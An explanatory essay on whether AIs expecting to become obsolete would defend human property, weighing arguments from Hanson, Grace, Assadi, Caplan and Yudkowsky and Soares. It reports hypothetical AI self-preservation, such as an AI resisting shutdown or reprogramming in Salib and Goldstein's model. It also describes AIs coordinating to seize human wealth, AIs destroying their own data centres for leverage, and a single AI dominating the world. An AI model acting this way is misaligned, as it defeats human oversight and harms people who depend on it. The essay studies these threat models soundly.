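# Would AIs that expect to become obsolete defend human property to protect their own?

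## The claim and where it came from

If machines came to do all useful work better and more cheaply than people, people might still live on what they own. Humans hold nearly all the world's land, buildings and company shares, and in a fast-growing economy run by artificial intelligence (AI), even a small part of that wealth could bring in a large income. The AIs might take that wealth, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and several later writers have suggested that they might leave it alone out of self-interest. AIs would own property too, and each kind of AI would expect better ones to overtake it some day. It would therefore have reason to fear a world in which the strong take property from those who are no longer useful.

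Suppose a couple owns a farm outside Lyon and some shares in a shipping company. Neither they nor any other human does anything that anyone would pay for. One kind of AI runs the ships. An older kind keeps the accounts and has bought three warehouses with its earnings. The newest kind designs the machines on which everyone depends, and it controls enough robots and electricity to seize every farm, including the couple's, in an afternoon. The accounting AIs have no fondness for the couple. But they know that newer software already does much of their work at a tenth of the price, and that if owners can lose everything once they stop being useful, they may lose their warehouses next. So they would refuse to register the stolen farms or trade with the thief. The newest AIs foresee this and expect to have successors of their own, so they never try to take the farms.

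The story treats property as a convention. A deed alone does not protect the couple's farm. They keep it because the land registry, the courts, the banks and any likely buyer all treat it as theirs, and each does so largely because it expects the others to. A bank that lent against stolen land would lose its money if everyone else still honoured the old deed, but the loan would be sound if everyone else had stopped honouring it. Property is a convention in the sense that either situation can last. Even a very strong thief needs others to accept its gains if it wants to sell them or borrow against them.

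Expropriation, which means taking property from its owners without their consent and without full payment, can do damage far beyond the amount taken because it can become a precedent, a past act that changes what everyone expects in cases they see as similar. Which cases they see as similar depends partly on focal points, which are outcomes that people or AIs settle on without any agreement because each expects the others to pick them. For example, two villages quarreling over a pasture may settle on a stream that crosses it as the border, even if the stream doesn't divide the pasture fairly. A society of AIs could settle on "respect every owner", but critics of the claim think it could quite safely settle on "respect every owner that is an AI" instead.

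The couple are rentiers, people who live on income from property and not from work. This is not a misfortune in itself. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, asked on Econlib whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they do not assemble cars. The couple's labour has become obsolete, meaning that something better has replaced it and it is no longer worth paying for. Hanson's example of obsolescence, in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), is the horse, which the car now beats at almost every transport task. Unlike the couple, horses owned no property, such as shares in car companies, that could give them an income.

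### Hanson's version, from 2009 to 2016

Hanson set out the idea in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would want in future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones without independent values. At a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, about two dozen participants had mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed the larger point. He wrote that someone who had to leave home and choose another country would look for people they knew and liked, cheap goods, and safety from theft and violence, and would hardly decide by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values.

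Hanson argues that while robots are only somewhat more capable than humans, humans should want them as productive, law-abiding partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, he says, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and cares mostly that the locals respect property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world, even if they were not central to it.

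The post gives little reason why robots would go on using the same law for both. Hanson offered one, an argument from precedent, in a 2012 journal comment on the philosopher David Chalmers. *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* treats tension between humans and machines as a case of the ordinary tension between generations. Hanson concluded, in a passage he quoted in his blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, that courts should enforce retirement and bequest contracts simply, consistently and for everyone, so that older generations can save for later life and pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties. Once such enforcement is deeply entrenched, he argued, descendants should hesitate to break it, for fear that contract practice in general would collapse, along with the larger institutions that depend on it.

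In *The Singularity*, his reply to commentators, Chalmers doubted that the comparison between generations holds when the gap in power is so large. He suggested that humans may have too little to offer to match what AIs could gain by other means, and that AIs may have little incentive to respect human law. He pointed to what has happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. His point about how little humans can offer counts against contracts in which the old buy the loyalty of the young, but counts less against the argument from precedent, in which AIs hold back because of what they might lose to one another. His point about law is harder to answer, because AIs could keep strict contracts among themselves under a new code that excludes human property titles.

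The best-known statement comes from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think and work as that person would. In the MIT interview, Hanson describes an economy of ems who typically run at 1,000 times human speed and are mostly copies of the few hundred most productive people. Their wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. All humans have to retire, but as a group they are rich and soon get richer, because they owned everything from which the new economy grew. Ems also become obsolete, and have to retire to a slower speed after a career of perhaps a hundred years as they experience time.

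Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans become the retirees of this world, in a passage that Caplan quotes in full in his Econlib review (2016). Workers today do not kill retirees and take their belongings, Hanson writes, partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political stability everyone relies on, and partly because workers have close social ties to retirees. He concedes that the comparison is weaker for ems, because people today expect to become retirees, whereas ems do not expect to become human. He replies that retired ems would be vulnerable in much the same ways as humans. Ems may therefore be reluctant to take humans' property if both depend on the same or closely connected institutions, and if many ems keep direct ties to humans. Katja Grace examined the idea in a 2012 post, and Assadi has proposed a version based on AIs' fear of their own obsolescence.

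Hanson's hope covered only humans who own part of the em economy. Seth Baum, reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, noted that in Hanson's account the others would probably starve. Baum also expected ems to trick or threaten the owners out of their wealth. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that less clever people have usually kept their property throughout history, and that retirees control great wealth today although they are physically, mentally and socially weaker than workers. These examples are fair evidence about gaps between humans, but much weaker evidence about a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human's.

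### Caplan's objection

Caplan argued against the passage using its own assumptions. Ems live through millennia in a single human year, so many generations of them would get the chance to rob humanity. Even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of doing it, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40%. If each generation robs humanity with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* generations does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 39% when *p* is 0.005 and *n* is 100.

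Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, again on his blog, that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could. A reasonable hope is not the same as "don't worry", and he had said plainly that the age of em might last only a year or two and that he could say little about what came after. Caplan was not satisfied. In his rejoinder he wrote that nobody had asked for guarantees: his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within about a year, and he wanted to know what was wrong with it. (He does not expect this outcome himself. He thinks people would select ems for docility, so that they would pose no serious threat.)

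The 40% figure depends heavily on the assumed length of a generation. At Hanson's typical speed, a human year contains 1,000 em years, so 100 generations a year means a new one every ten em years. With thirty-year generations, there are 33 a year and the risk falls to 15%. If a generation lasts for a full century-long career, there are ten a year and the risk is about 5%. Even at 5% a year, the cumulative risk exceeds 50% within fifteen years, so assuming longer generations postpones the trouble but doesn't remove it.

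A better reply is that Caplan assumes every generation carries the same independent risk. If property is a convention, a long record of respect for it gives the next generation more reason to expect respect, so the risk could shrink over time. If it started at 0.5% and halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed 1%. The risk could equally rise as ems came to have less in common with humans. Caplan's arithmetic does show that a low initial risk is not enough. For humans to keep their property over a long stretch of AI history, the AIs' reasons to respect it have to hold steady or grow stronger.

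### Two claims that resemble it

Some writers expect AIs to stay at peace with humans because humans will still have something to sell. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Salib and Goldstein (2026), begins with an AI whose goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it. The company will want to switch it off or reprogram it, since an AI whose goals fit better is worth more. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and each side has reason to strike first and hard. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They argue that merely promising not to switch AIs off would not help much, because humans could not credibly commit to keeping that promise as AIs grew more capable.

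Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. Humans could then sell an AI computing time in return for something like a cancer treatment, and courts could enforce a bargain of that size. Trade can go on indefinitely, whereas a war can happen only once. If trade brings an AI a gain *g* in each period, and the AI values each period's gain at a fraction *d* of the previous period's, then unending trade is worth *g*/(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.99, that is a hundred times one period's gain. The AI does better by keeping the peace whenever the value of trade exceeds what it would expect to win by fighting.

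This works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labour may keep its value even when AIs are better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of an AI's time yields $10,000 of research or $100 of gardening, and a human hour yields $20 of gardening. An AI that gardens for an hour gives up $10,000 of research to do work that five human hours would cover, so it gains by hiring the human. Comparative advantage makes some trade worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the wage will cover a human's food and land, which AIs may want for other purposes. Salib also told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the dilemma disappears for an AI so strong that it has nothing to fear from humans. The claim about obsolescence is meant for the world after human labour has lost its value. In that world the couple outside Lyon have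 nothing to sell, and any protection must come from the AIs' dealings with each other.

Other people hope that AIs will spare humans because the AIs care about them. If developers could reliably build such AIs, nobody would need an argument about precedents. Hanson offered law as an alternative because he thought it far easier to entrench contract enforcement than to prove that every later generation of AI would keep benign values. Chalmers replied that relying on law still requires AIs whose values fall within a suitable range. Hanson's own passage on retirees also appeals partly to affection, since it mentions social ties between ems and humans, but the claim in its pure form does not depend on such ties.

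### Whether an AI can own anything today

The claim depends on AIs owning property, and in late 2026 the law gives them almost no way to do so. US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. A bill in the Ohio Legislature would go further and bar AI systems from holding title to any property, including land and financial accounts, and a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives contains a similar ban. Salib told Filan that if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, emptied a wallet of digital coins that GPT-6 had been using, the coins would legally have been his in the first place.

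The closest thing to an exception is a draft Delaware bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the "artificial intelligence company", which an AI would manage and which would not need directors or staff. The Next Web reported in July that nobody had offered AI agents a legal identity before. The law firm Fasken, in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), explains that such a company could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, within a supervised trial that excludes banking. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. Even if it passes, each company must have a member, either a human or another company, that holds the stake in the business much as a shareholder would.

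## The case that AIs facing obsolescence would defend human property

Suppose the law has changed, and AIs own land, shares and savings alongside humans. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, explained in her 2012 post how law and precedent might then protect the weak, even among very powerful machines. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, a blog essay he last edited in January 2026, applied similar reasoning to humans who live entirely on what they own. The following month, on episode 48 of AXRP, Filan's podcast, he explained why AIs would one day be in the same position. Their reasoning comes to five premises and a conclusion:

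1. Many AIs of differing ability own property under the same law as humans, and no one of them is stronger than all the others together.
2. Owners are safe because most of the others will side with anyone who comes under attack, and each expects the rest to do so.
3. If a group of AIs took everything humans own and got away with it, every AI would have to think another such seizure more likely.
4. Each AI expects a time when better AIs do its work and it lives on its property, or it depends on other AIs that expect this.
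5. An AI's share of the loot is worth less than the security, work and trade it would lose.
6. Therefore AIs will refuse to join in taking human property, and will act against any AI that tries.

### Law as a promise to take the victim's side

Grace doubted Hanson's claim that law was humans' best protection against superintelligent robots, but she later changed her mind, at least somewhat. She had thought that law might restrain AIs about as clever as humans, but not far more powerful ones. A simple calculation seems to support her doubt. A powerful AI gains by taking a person's property whenever the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds what the person would have produced with it. Once a cheap AI can replace the person immediately, almost any human property meets this condition. Grace changed her mind when she noticed that this calculation describes one AI dealing with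 one human and then assumes the same result for many of each.

Grace starts with a group in which no member is stronger than the rest combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes, and everyone suffers from the constant conflict. Law lets them escape this because a very large group commits in advance to help whoever is attacked in any smaller fight. A strong AI that robs a weak one then faces a group far stronger than itself. The victim doesn't have to be strong or useful. But the majority, which Grace measures by power rather than headcount, has to keep its commitment, and it could decide to exclude humans.

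One reason the newest AIs might not seize human property is that the plan would be dangerous to organise. To take the farm outside Lyon and every other human holding, they would have to win over a majority before word reached anyone loyal to the law. If they approached the AIs that run the ships, those AIs could report them and would risk punishment for keeping quiet, so their safest course would be to refuse or to expose the plan. Each recruit would bring the plotters closer to a majority, but would also make discovery more likely and make the plot look more serious to everyone else.

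Grace then supposes that this danger is gone and that every AI could join a raid that was certain to succeed. Many should still decline, because they would then belong to a smaller group that had successfully looted one of its minorities. Everyone would expect more AIs to join the next raid, which would make joining safer and the raid more likely. An AI invited to the first raid therefore has to consider its chance of being a victim of the second. Some AIs may be confident of staying on the winning side, but the raid needs a majority, and the others would still have reason to worry.

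This reasoning weakens as power is concentrated in fewer AIs. Three AIs that together are as powerful as everyone else can arrange a takeover much more easily than millions can. Grace thinks a huge gap between AIs and humans is not a problem in itself as long as there are many powerful AIs, but she warned that an obvious dividing line between the two groups could let AIs treat looting humans as a special case.

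Hanson had made much the same argument before his 2012 comment on Chalmers. He wrote *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009) the day after *Prefer Law to Values*, for readers worried that robots would exterminate humans. He thought the fear of being next already protected retirees and the idle rich. He also quoted his 1994 essay on uploads (ems), in which short people refrain from killing tall people because blond people might be killed the following week. The argument is easier to make in that case than for humans and AIs, since no sharp line separates the short from the tall.

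Hanson added that a group with close ties to the rest of society would hear of the plan early, retaliate against the plotters and suggest other victims. Humans would be less able to do this once they no longer worked beside AIs or thought at a similar speed. The protection of human property would then depend more on AIs' fear that their own would be taken next.

That fear need not be great to deter AIs if humans own little. Suppose humans hold a fraction *h* of all wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose the seizure also raises each AI's chance of later losing everything from zero to *q*. On average, an AI ends up with (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) times its original wealth, so it loses if *q* is greater than *h*. If humans own 5% of all wealth, an added risk of 6% is enough to make the seizure a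 loss on average. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more and invest it, and the fear needed to deter them shrinks as *h* falls. The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the damage to the economy, which both favour restraint. It also leaves out the delay before any loss, which favours seizure if the AI is impatient. Most importantly, it does not establish whether robbing humans would raise *q* noticeably.

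### Alaska and the rules AIs might choose instead

Assadi makes the point with Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Each of the roughly 340 million other Americans would gain about $3,000. Assadi thinks nobody proposes this partly because Americans feel affection for Alaskans, but mainly because those in other states would fear for their own property. Even people who kept their property would find less to buy, because people who might lose everything tomorrow have little reason to work or invest. He cites the collapse of production under Russia's war communism as an example.

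On AXRP, Filan objected that the reasons not to rob Alaskans do not clearly apply to humans who produce nothing and own things that much cleverer AIs want. Alaskans would put up some fight, other Americans can easily imagine being in their place, and the country would lose what they produce. Assadi answered that weak groups, such as insurgents, often inflict heavy damage before they lose, and that humans might blow up some things the AIs value. Filan granted that rich AIs would have more for humans to destroy, but said they might also be much better at guarding it. Assadi set that point aside as complicated and somewhat separate.

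Grace had already noted that society's not conspiring against left-handed people is poor evidence for the power of law, because empathy would explain it equally well. The same is true of Alaska, which Assadi told Filan he meant as a hypothetical, not as evidence. The example does show that people often don't take what they have the power to take. It is harder to tell how much of this restraint would survive without affection, resistance or lost output.

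Assadi argues that secure property is a focal point that can protect even owners who have no friends, no weapons and nothing to trade. His argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, therefore does not rely on human labour. It also allows for AIs with very strange goals, such as the standard AI safety example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Assadi argues that such an AI could earn wages, invest them and buy paperclips, and that it would rebel only if it expected to get more from a risky revolution.

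He accepts that this works only if AIs would lose by settling on a different rule, and he considers three: a single superintelligence owns everything, only AIs with superhuman powers of coordination own things, or only AIs do. He has no defence against the first, because a single superintelligence would have no other AIs to alarm. He argues against the third that most natural divisions in the world don't lead to war, and that AIs without rights would have more reason to see humans as the opposing side.

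Even perfectly rational parties can fail to coordinate, either because each has private information that it cannot credibly reveal or because neither can bind its future self. Some people expect AIs to overcome this by showing each other their source code. Assadi replies that a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AIs, is opaque even to itself, so reading it doesn't reveal what it will do. Rival AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot", a further AI to enforce their agreement, but one side might hide a back door in it. As long as AIs have to predict one another from past behaviour, he argues, they will trust an AI less if it has robbed humans.

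This is a good argument against perfect coordination, but AIs could seize human property without it. They would need only enough trust to carry out one joint act against victims who can barely resist. Assadi also argues that a difference in skill alone is not enough to provoke a seizure. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people with legal and software systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it does not take his cart. On AXRP, Assadi added the condition that both started out in the same system of property. That condition matters because the ice-cream seller has courts and police that Amazon did not build and cannot replace. Humans would be in a similar position only if the AIs kept the old courts running or had strong reasons to build new ones that also served humans.

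### The ladder from humans to the best AIs

In the interview, Assadi described a future with three kinds of AI above humans. The A AIs are the weakest, the C AIs are the best, and the B AIs are in between. All three do useful work, while humans do none. If the others took everything from humans, the A AIs would notice that they were at the bottom and could be the next to lose everything.

Filan replied that the A AIs might have nothing to fear. They still do some useful work, even if B and C do more, so society could cut off only those who produce nothing. He thought this was "not crazy reasoning", and it seems to remove the threat. An A AI that keeps accounts can show that it does useful work, but the couple outside Lyon cannot.

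Assadi answered that the A AIs will eventually stop being useful, because newer AIs will do all their work. The A AIs will then be left with the property they have built up, "in exactly the same position as the humans", and the rule they helped to establish will apply to them. He said that a norm that those who do not work shall not eat is bad for anyone who plans to retire. On this view, Filan's line between useful and useless protects the A AIs only temporarily, because they will become useless themselves, as will the B AIs and the C AIs if progress continues.

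The timing helps the argument in one respect, because the A AIs would have to object while others still need their work, which is when their objection carries weight. If they wait until they are idle, they will have as little to bargain with as humans do. But they want protection in the future, and their objection secures it only if later AIs remember the precedent and expect to become obsolete too. Filan made this condition explicit by restating the argument to assume that AI progress continues and that practically every AI expects newer ones to overtake it. Assadi agreed that this would be enough.

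He gave another argument for the same conclusion, which he called even more speculative. AIs might want to stop working, as a startup founder might work very hard for ten years and then sail around the world on a yacht. They would then want secure savings even if no better AI ever came along. Filan doubted that companies would build such AIs, since buyers of labour would prefer workers that never want to retire. Assadi mostly agreed, though he noted that an AI might work harder if it looked forward to enjoying its wealth. He said he had no idea whether AIs would want to retire and did not want to base any argument on it.

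Filan also tested the argument against how humans treat pigs. If fear of stronger successors made the strong kind to the weak, humans might be expected to spare pigs now so that AIs would later spare humans, but they don't. Assadi replied that animals don't follow any rule against killing, so humans break no shared norm by killing them. He added that most people have never considered how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that more AIs are coming. Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have considered how AIs might treat humans.

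That observation counts modestly against the argument. Few people believe that a future AI would treat humans' eating of pork as a precedent, and pigs have never held property under the law that protects humans. The A AIs would see a much closer parallel if a court canceled the couple's deed to the farm while the AIs' own deeds were in the same registry. Still, the people in Filan's example show that one can foresee one's own successors without changing one's behavior.

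### AIs that never become obsolete

Some AIs may never have to fear obsolescence, either because progress eventually runs out or because the best AIs can upgrade themselves forever. Assadi replied that such AIs would still employ and trade with others, and if those others feared for their property, the best AIs would suffer too. They might face a general strike. Even if they survived it, labour would cost them more, so robbing humans might not be worth the trouble.

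Filan gave an example in which the best AIs, which will never become obsolete, make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs make up the other 40%, and humans don't work. If the best AIs rob humans, the weaker AIs worry that they will be robbed next, so they stop working or demand higher pay.

A strike requires the weaker AIs to act together, and each would gain by working while the others struck. But each has reason to demand higher pay, whatever the others do. Suppose a weaker AI saves half its wages and, after the seizure of human property, sees a 10% chance of losing those savings. Its pay is then worth 5% less on average, so it needs a raise of about 5% to be as well off as before. If the weaker AIs earn 40% of all wages, their raises would cost about 2% of the economy's total wages each year. The best AIs would have to weigh that cost against the value of whatever humans still owned.

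*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a related check on theft, in which humans can withhold a product that the AI wants, such as zinc. If they expect the AI to steal what they make, they make so little that stealing stops being worthwhile. The weaker AIs in Filan's example would have the same kind of leverage. But the zinc producers are protecting themselves, whereas idle humans would depend on the weaker AIs to withhold work on humans' behalf. The weaker AIs would do that only if they saw the seizure of human property as a threat to their own.

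Filan then asked why the best AIs should not get rid of the weaker ones as well. They could run more copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers, and production would rise. This makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for people, who cannot copy themselves. As Assadi put it, human invaders could not produce an "Alaskan Guive and Alaskan Daniel", although they could use the land to raise more children.

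Assadi first replied that computers are much easier to ruin than land. If the weaker AIs ran in one data centre and knew that an attack was coming, they could blow up the data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan answered that owners would guard computers more closely as they became more valuable. Assadi thought history suggested the opposite, since early computers filled locked rooms, while he had dropped his own laptop many times. Filan replied that the laptop was not a very important computer. He also thought it was harder for an AI such as Claude, Anthropic's model, to destroy itself than for a person, though Assadi expected that millions of AIs with jobs and bank accounts would find a way if it improved their bargaining position. They agreed that the question was open.

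His other reply was that some work suits small AIs. Large models cost more to run, so nobody wants to build one for a simple, repetitive task. If the economy always needs small models, the best AIs gain little by destroying the current ones, because they would have to replace them. Filan said that the largest model is often the best choice because it finishes sooner, but he accepted that small models are useful for some tasks.

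The reply about small models shows that the best AIs would still need small models, but not that they would need those particular ones, or any with savings to protect. An employer that controls the hardware could copy a small model that never asks for wages. The strike therefore works best when weaker AIs control their own computers, have skills that are expensive to replace, and can stop work without being switched off. If the weaker AIs lack these advantages, the best AIs have little reason to fear a strike.

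### If one AI breaks ranks

Even if most AIs would defend human property, a single AI might be enough to start a seizure, as Filan suggested on AXRP. He said that broken property rights are hard to repair, and that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying some kind of expropriation even when it would not be rational. Assadi agreed that once a seizure had begun, other AIs would have less reason to hold back, and he found the prospect "somewhat concerning".

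Filan did not say how many AIs there would be. If 200 AIs each independently had a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, the formula behind Caplan's objection gives a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) that at least one would try. Caplan was counting successive generations, but these AIs all exist at once, so the danger grows with their number as well as with time. This complicates a theory that needs many AIs, because a large and varied population makes it hard to assemble a majority for a seizure but also contains more AIs that might start one on their own.

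Assadi answered that AIs might police one another, because any seizure would undermine the system they all relied on. If the other AIs stopped nine attempts in ten, the 63% would fall to about 10%, and if they stopped 99 in a hundred, it would fall to about 1%. They could manage this because, on Grace's account of law, a lone thief faces the combined strength of everyone else. Assadi said the United States should have done the same when settlers moved onto Cherokee land. Filan observed that the country would have found it hard to police Andrew Jackson, its president. It is much less clear what restrains a strong enforcer than what restrains ordinary thieves.

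The calculation also assumes that the 200 AIs decide independently. If they are copies of one model, they may nearly always make the same choice. The chance of any attempt then falls towards 0.5%, but an attempt would involve all of them and leave none to police it. Humans would be safest if the AIs were varied enough that most would oppose any given seizure, and if each kind were unlikely to begin one.

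The argument depends on the possibility of a chain reaction, because AIs have reason to protect human property only if its loss would spread to their own. The risk of a chain reaction deters AIs that think ahead, but it also means more damage if a reckless one seizes property anyway.

### Assadi's odds and what the argument needs

Assadi thinks humans would still be at some risk if AIs had property rights. When Filan asked him for the risk of something like extinction or human slavery if the world followed Assadi's advice, he first said 5%, then settled on 5 to 10%. Without property rights for AIs, he thought the risk might be twice as high. He gave these figures off the cuff. They exclude smaller losses, such as the property he expects some people to lose as wars and revolutions continue.

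Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks and are graded. It sells these to leading AI labs, and its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy. People who would lose their jobs to this automation would want to know whether they could safely live off their property, so the company has an interest in the answer being yes. That is a reason not to rely on Assadi's percentages, though it doesn't make any of his premises false.

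Assadi estimates that most of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of them, that very quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy. Such an AI could meet all its own needs, so it would lose nothing if everyone else stopped working. Assadi says property rights cannot solve this problem. He would also worry, though less, about a slow rise by one AI without rivals or a fast rise by twenty. The argument holds only if there are many levels of AI and most of them either expect something better to replace them or deal with AIs that do.

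The argument also needs AIs whose goals money can serve. An AI that hated humans might value harming them more than any amount of secure property, and Assadi granted that property rights would not make such an AI safe. Filan wondered whether training AIs on human values might make such hatred more likely, since an AI with arbitrary goals would have little reason to think about humans. Assadi found the idea plausible but did not believe it. Human behaviour matters too, and he was "not at all optimistic" about a world in which humans carried out many terrorist attacks on AIs, because robbing or killing the attackers would no longer frighten peaceful owners.

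Finally, somebody has to build AIs that own what they earn. Filan suggested in his earlier interview with Salib that this might amount to a pause in AI development, since few companies would pay to train a worker that kept all its wages. Assadi answers that companies could train AIs to hand over much of their pay willingly, or could keep a share in each AI's earnings. Filan objected that a company able to train AIs to give up their pay willingly could train them to do whatever it liked, and would hardly need property rights for protection. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to train this way, but he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations, and he wants humans and AIs to share a working system of property before that happens. If he is right, the later AIs, whose values nobody can now predict, would most need a reason to respect human property.

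## The case that AIs could take from humans and stay safe themselves

A critic can accept Grace's account of law, agree that AIs would gain by defending one another's property, and still expect the couple outside Lyon to lose their farm. The AIs could draw an exclusion line, under which property rights protect AIs but not humans. If each AI were sure that the others would only ever rob humans, seizing a farm would give no AI a reason to fear for its own warehouses.

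### Hume's weaker creatures

The philosopher David Hume described a similar arrangement in 1751, in section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He argued that people have rules of justice, by which he mostly meant rules about property, because such rules are useful. To show this, he imagined conditions that would make them useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother to divide it up. People in a starving city would take bread wherever they found it, and an honest man who found himself among ruffians would arm himself with any sword he could reach.

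Hume then imagined rational creatures that lived among people but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people should treat them gently out of humanity but would not owe them justice. He wrote that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," so the creatures could own nothing against their masters' wishes.

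Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the paragraph controversial and connects it with the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power. *Hume on Resentment* points out how social the relationship sounds, with its commands, obedience and tenure, although Hume denies that it is a society. Humans could end up in much the same position. The couple's name might stay in the land registry for years, and the AIs might let them keep living on the farm, but the entry would protect them only until some AI wanted the land.

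Hume thought that humans stood in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans' great superiority had tempted them to see American Indians in the same way, and to abandon all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also wrote that men in many nations denied women all property. Men were strong enough to keep this up when united, but he thought women could usually break the alliance with their charm. Apart from charm, excluding women was difficult because men lived with them. Hanson's hope that ems would keep close ties to humans rests on the same difficulty.

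Hume's conclusion depends on his stated condition that the strong never suffer any inconvenience from using such power. In his example, the strong also never become weak. Suppose instead that every man knew he would become one of the weak creatures at sixty. Rules protecting the creatures' possessions would then be very useful to a man of fifty-nine, and by Hume's own test they would belong to justice. His passage therefore supports the critics only if AIs could rob humans without making themselves worse off, which Assadi denies.

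### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that AIs would lose very little by robbing humans. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and a page of its online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, discusses property. They are not sure there would be several rival AIs, because one might use an early breakthrough to dominate the rest, or several might merge. But for the sake of argument, they suppose that many AIs live together under laws of their own.

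In Assadi's account, an AI that robbed humans would look like a thief to other AIs, which would then avoid dealing with it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn thinks he is a thief. An AI could likewise violate human property rights and respect those of AIs without contradiction, and the other AIs would understand this. Two AIs could agree on what belonged to each of them without agreeing that most of the Earth belonged to humans, who could do little to defend it.

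The example works because almost everyone thinks it normal to take eggs. Suppose that 90% of AIs respect every owner, 8% would rob humans but never AIs, and 2% would rob anyone they safely could. An AI that robs a human must be among the 10% willing to do so, so the chance that it would also rob AIs rises from 2% to 20%. Other AIs would be wise to avoid it. Now suppose instead that 10% respect every owner, 88% would rob humans but never AIs, and 2% would rob anyone they safely could. The same robbery then raises the chance from 2% to about 2.2%, so other AIs learn almost nothing from it.

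Leaving humans alone and robbing them could each last as the common practice among AIs. Where most AIs leave humans alone, an AI that robs them loses business, which deters the others, but there is no such penalty where most AIs rob humans. The example of the hen shows that a society can take from one group without any loss of trust. It doesn't show that AIs would form such a society, especially if they began in one where robbing humans was a crime.

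The example also deals only with reputation. The accounting AIs might be certain that the newest AIs would never rob a working AI, and still wonder how those AIs would treat an idle one. Hens lose their eggs because they are hens, and no farmer expects to become a hen. Human owners could lose their farms either because they are human or because they no longer do anything useful. An ageing AI would have reason to care which, because it might stop being useful too.

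In *On Owning Galaxies*, a post from January 2026, Simon Lermen says he thinks human property would fall outside the AIs' property system. He grants that AIs might recognise one another's property for the same reason that countries observe international law, which is that war is often worse for them. But humans "wouldn't be parties to their agreements." He writes that dogs mark their territory on trees and humans have contracts, and that superhuman AIs will have something different again.

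His description best fits AIs that confront humanity from outside and draft their agreements afterwards. Assadi expects AIs to enter the human economy gradually, because they are already far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others that children can do. They would buy their first warehouses under human law, with deeds in the same registry as the couple's. To exclude humans, they would have to leave that system together and settle who got the farms, who owed what on the mortgages, and what happened to companies that humans and AIs owned together. This would be difficult, but AIs would have to do it only once.

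### A city that belongs to mice

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask readers to imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and leaves every big decision to them. These are ordinary mice, which might choose by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power. They think the arrangement obviously would not last, even though nobody could predict the day of the revolution or the form of the next government. They expect the same of a world where humans, rather than far more capable AIs, own almost everything.

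The mice have a harder task than the couple outside Lyon, who need only keep their title. The mice are supposed to govern, but somebody has to interpret every decision they make, and that person soon makes the decisions instead. A baby who inherits an apartment building can't manage it, but keeps it because trustees and courts act on the baby's behalf. Helpless owners depend entirely on other people's willingness to enforce their rights, and nobody has a reason to do that for the mice. Assadi claims that humans would have somebody with a reason, because some of the AIs enforcing the law would expect to become helpless owners themselves.

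AIs would also gain more from a seizure if humans held a larger share of wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would much prefer robbing humans to "a joint hallucination" in which slow, stupid primates control nearly everything on Earth. By the earlier calculation, a seizure leaves AIs worse off if it raises their own chance of ruin by more than humans' share of wealth. If humans own 90% of everything, the seizure makes every AI ten times richer, and only an added risk of ruin above 90% would deter them. Human property would therefore be in most danger if AIs gained the power to take it before they had earned much of their own.

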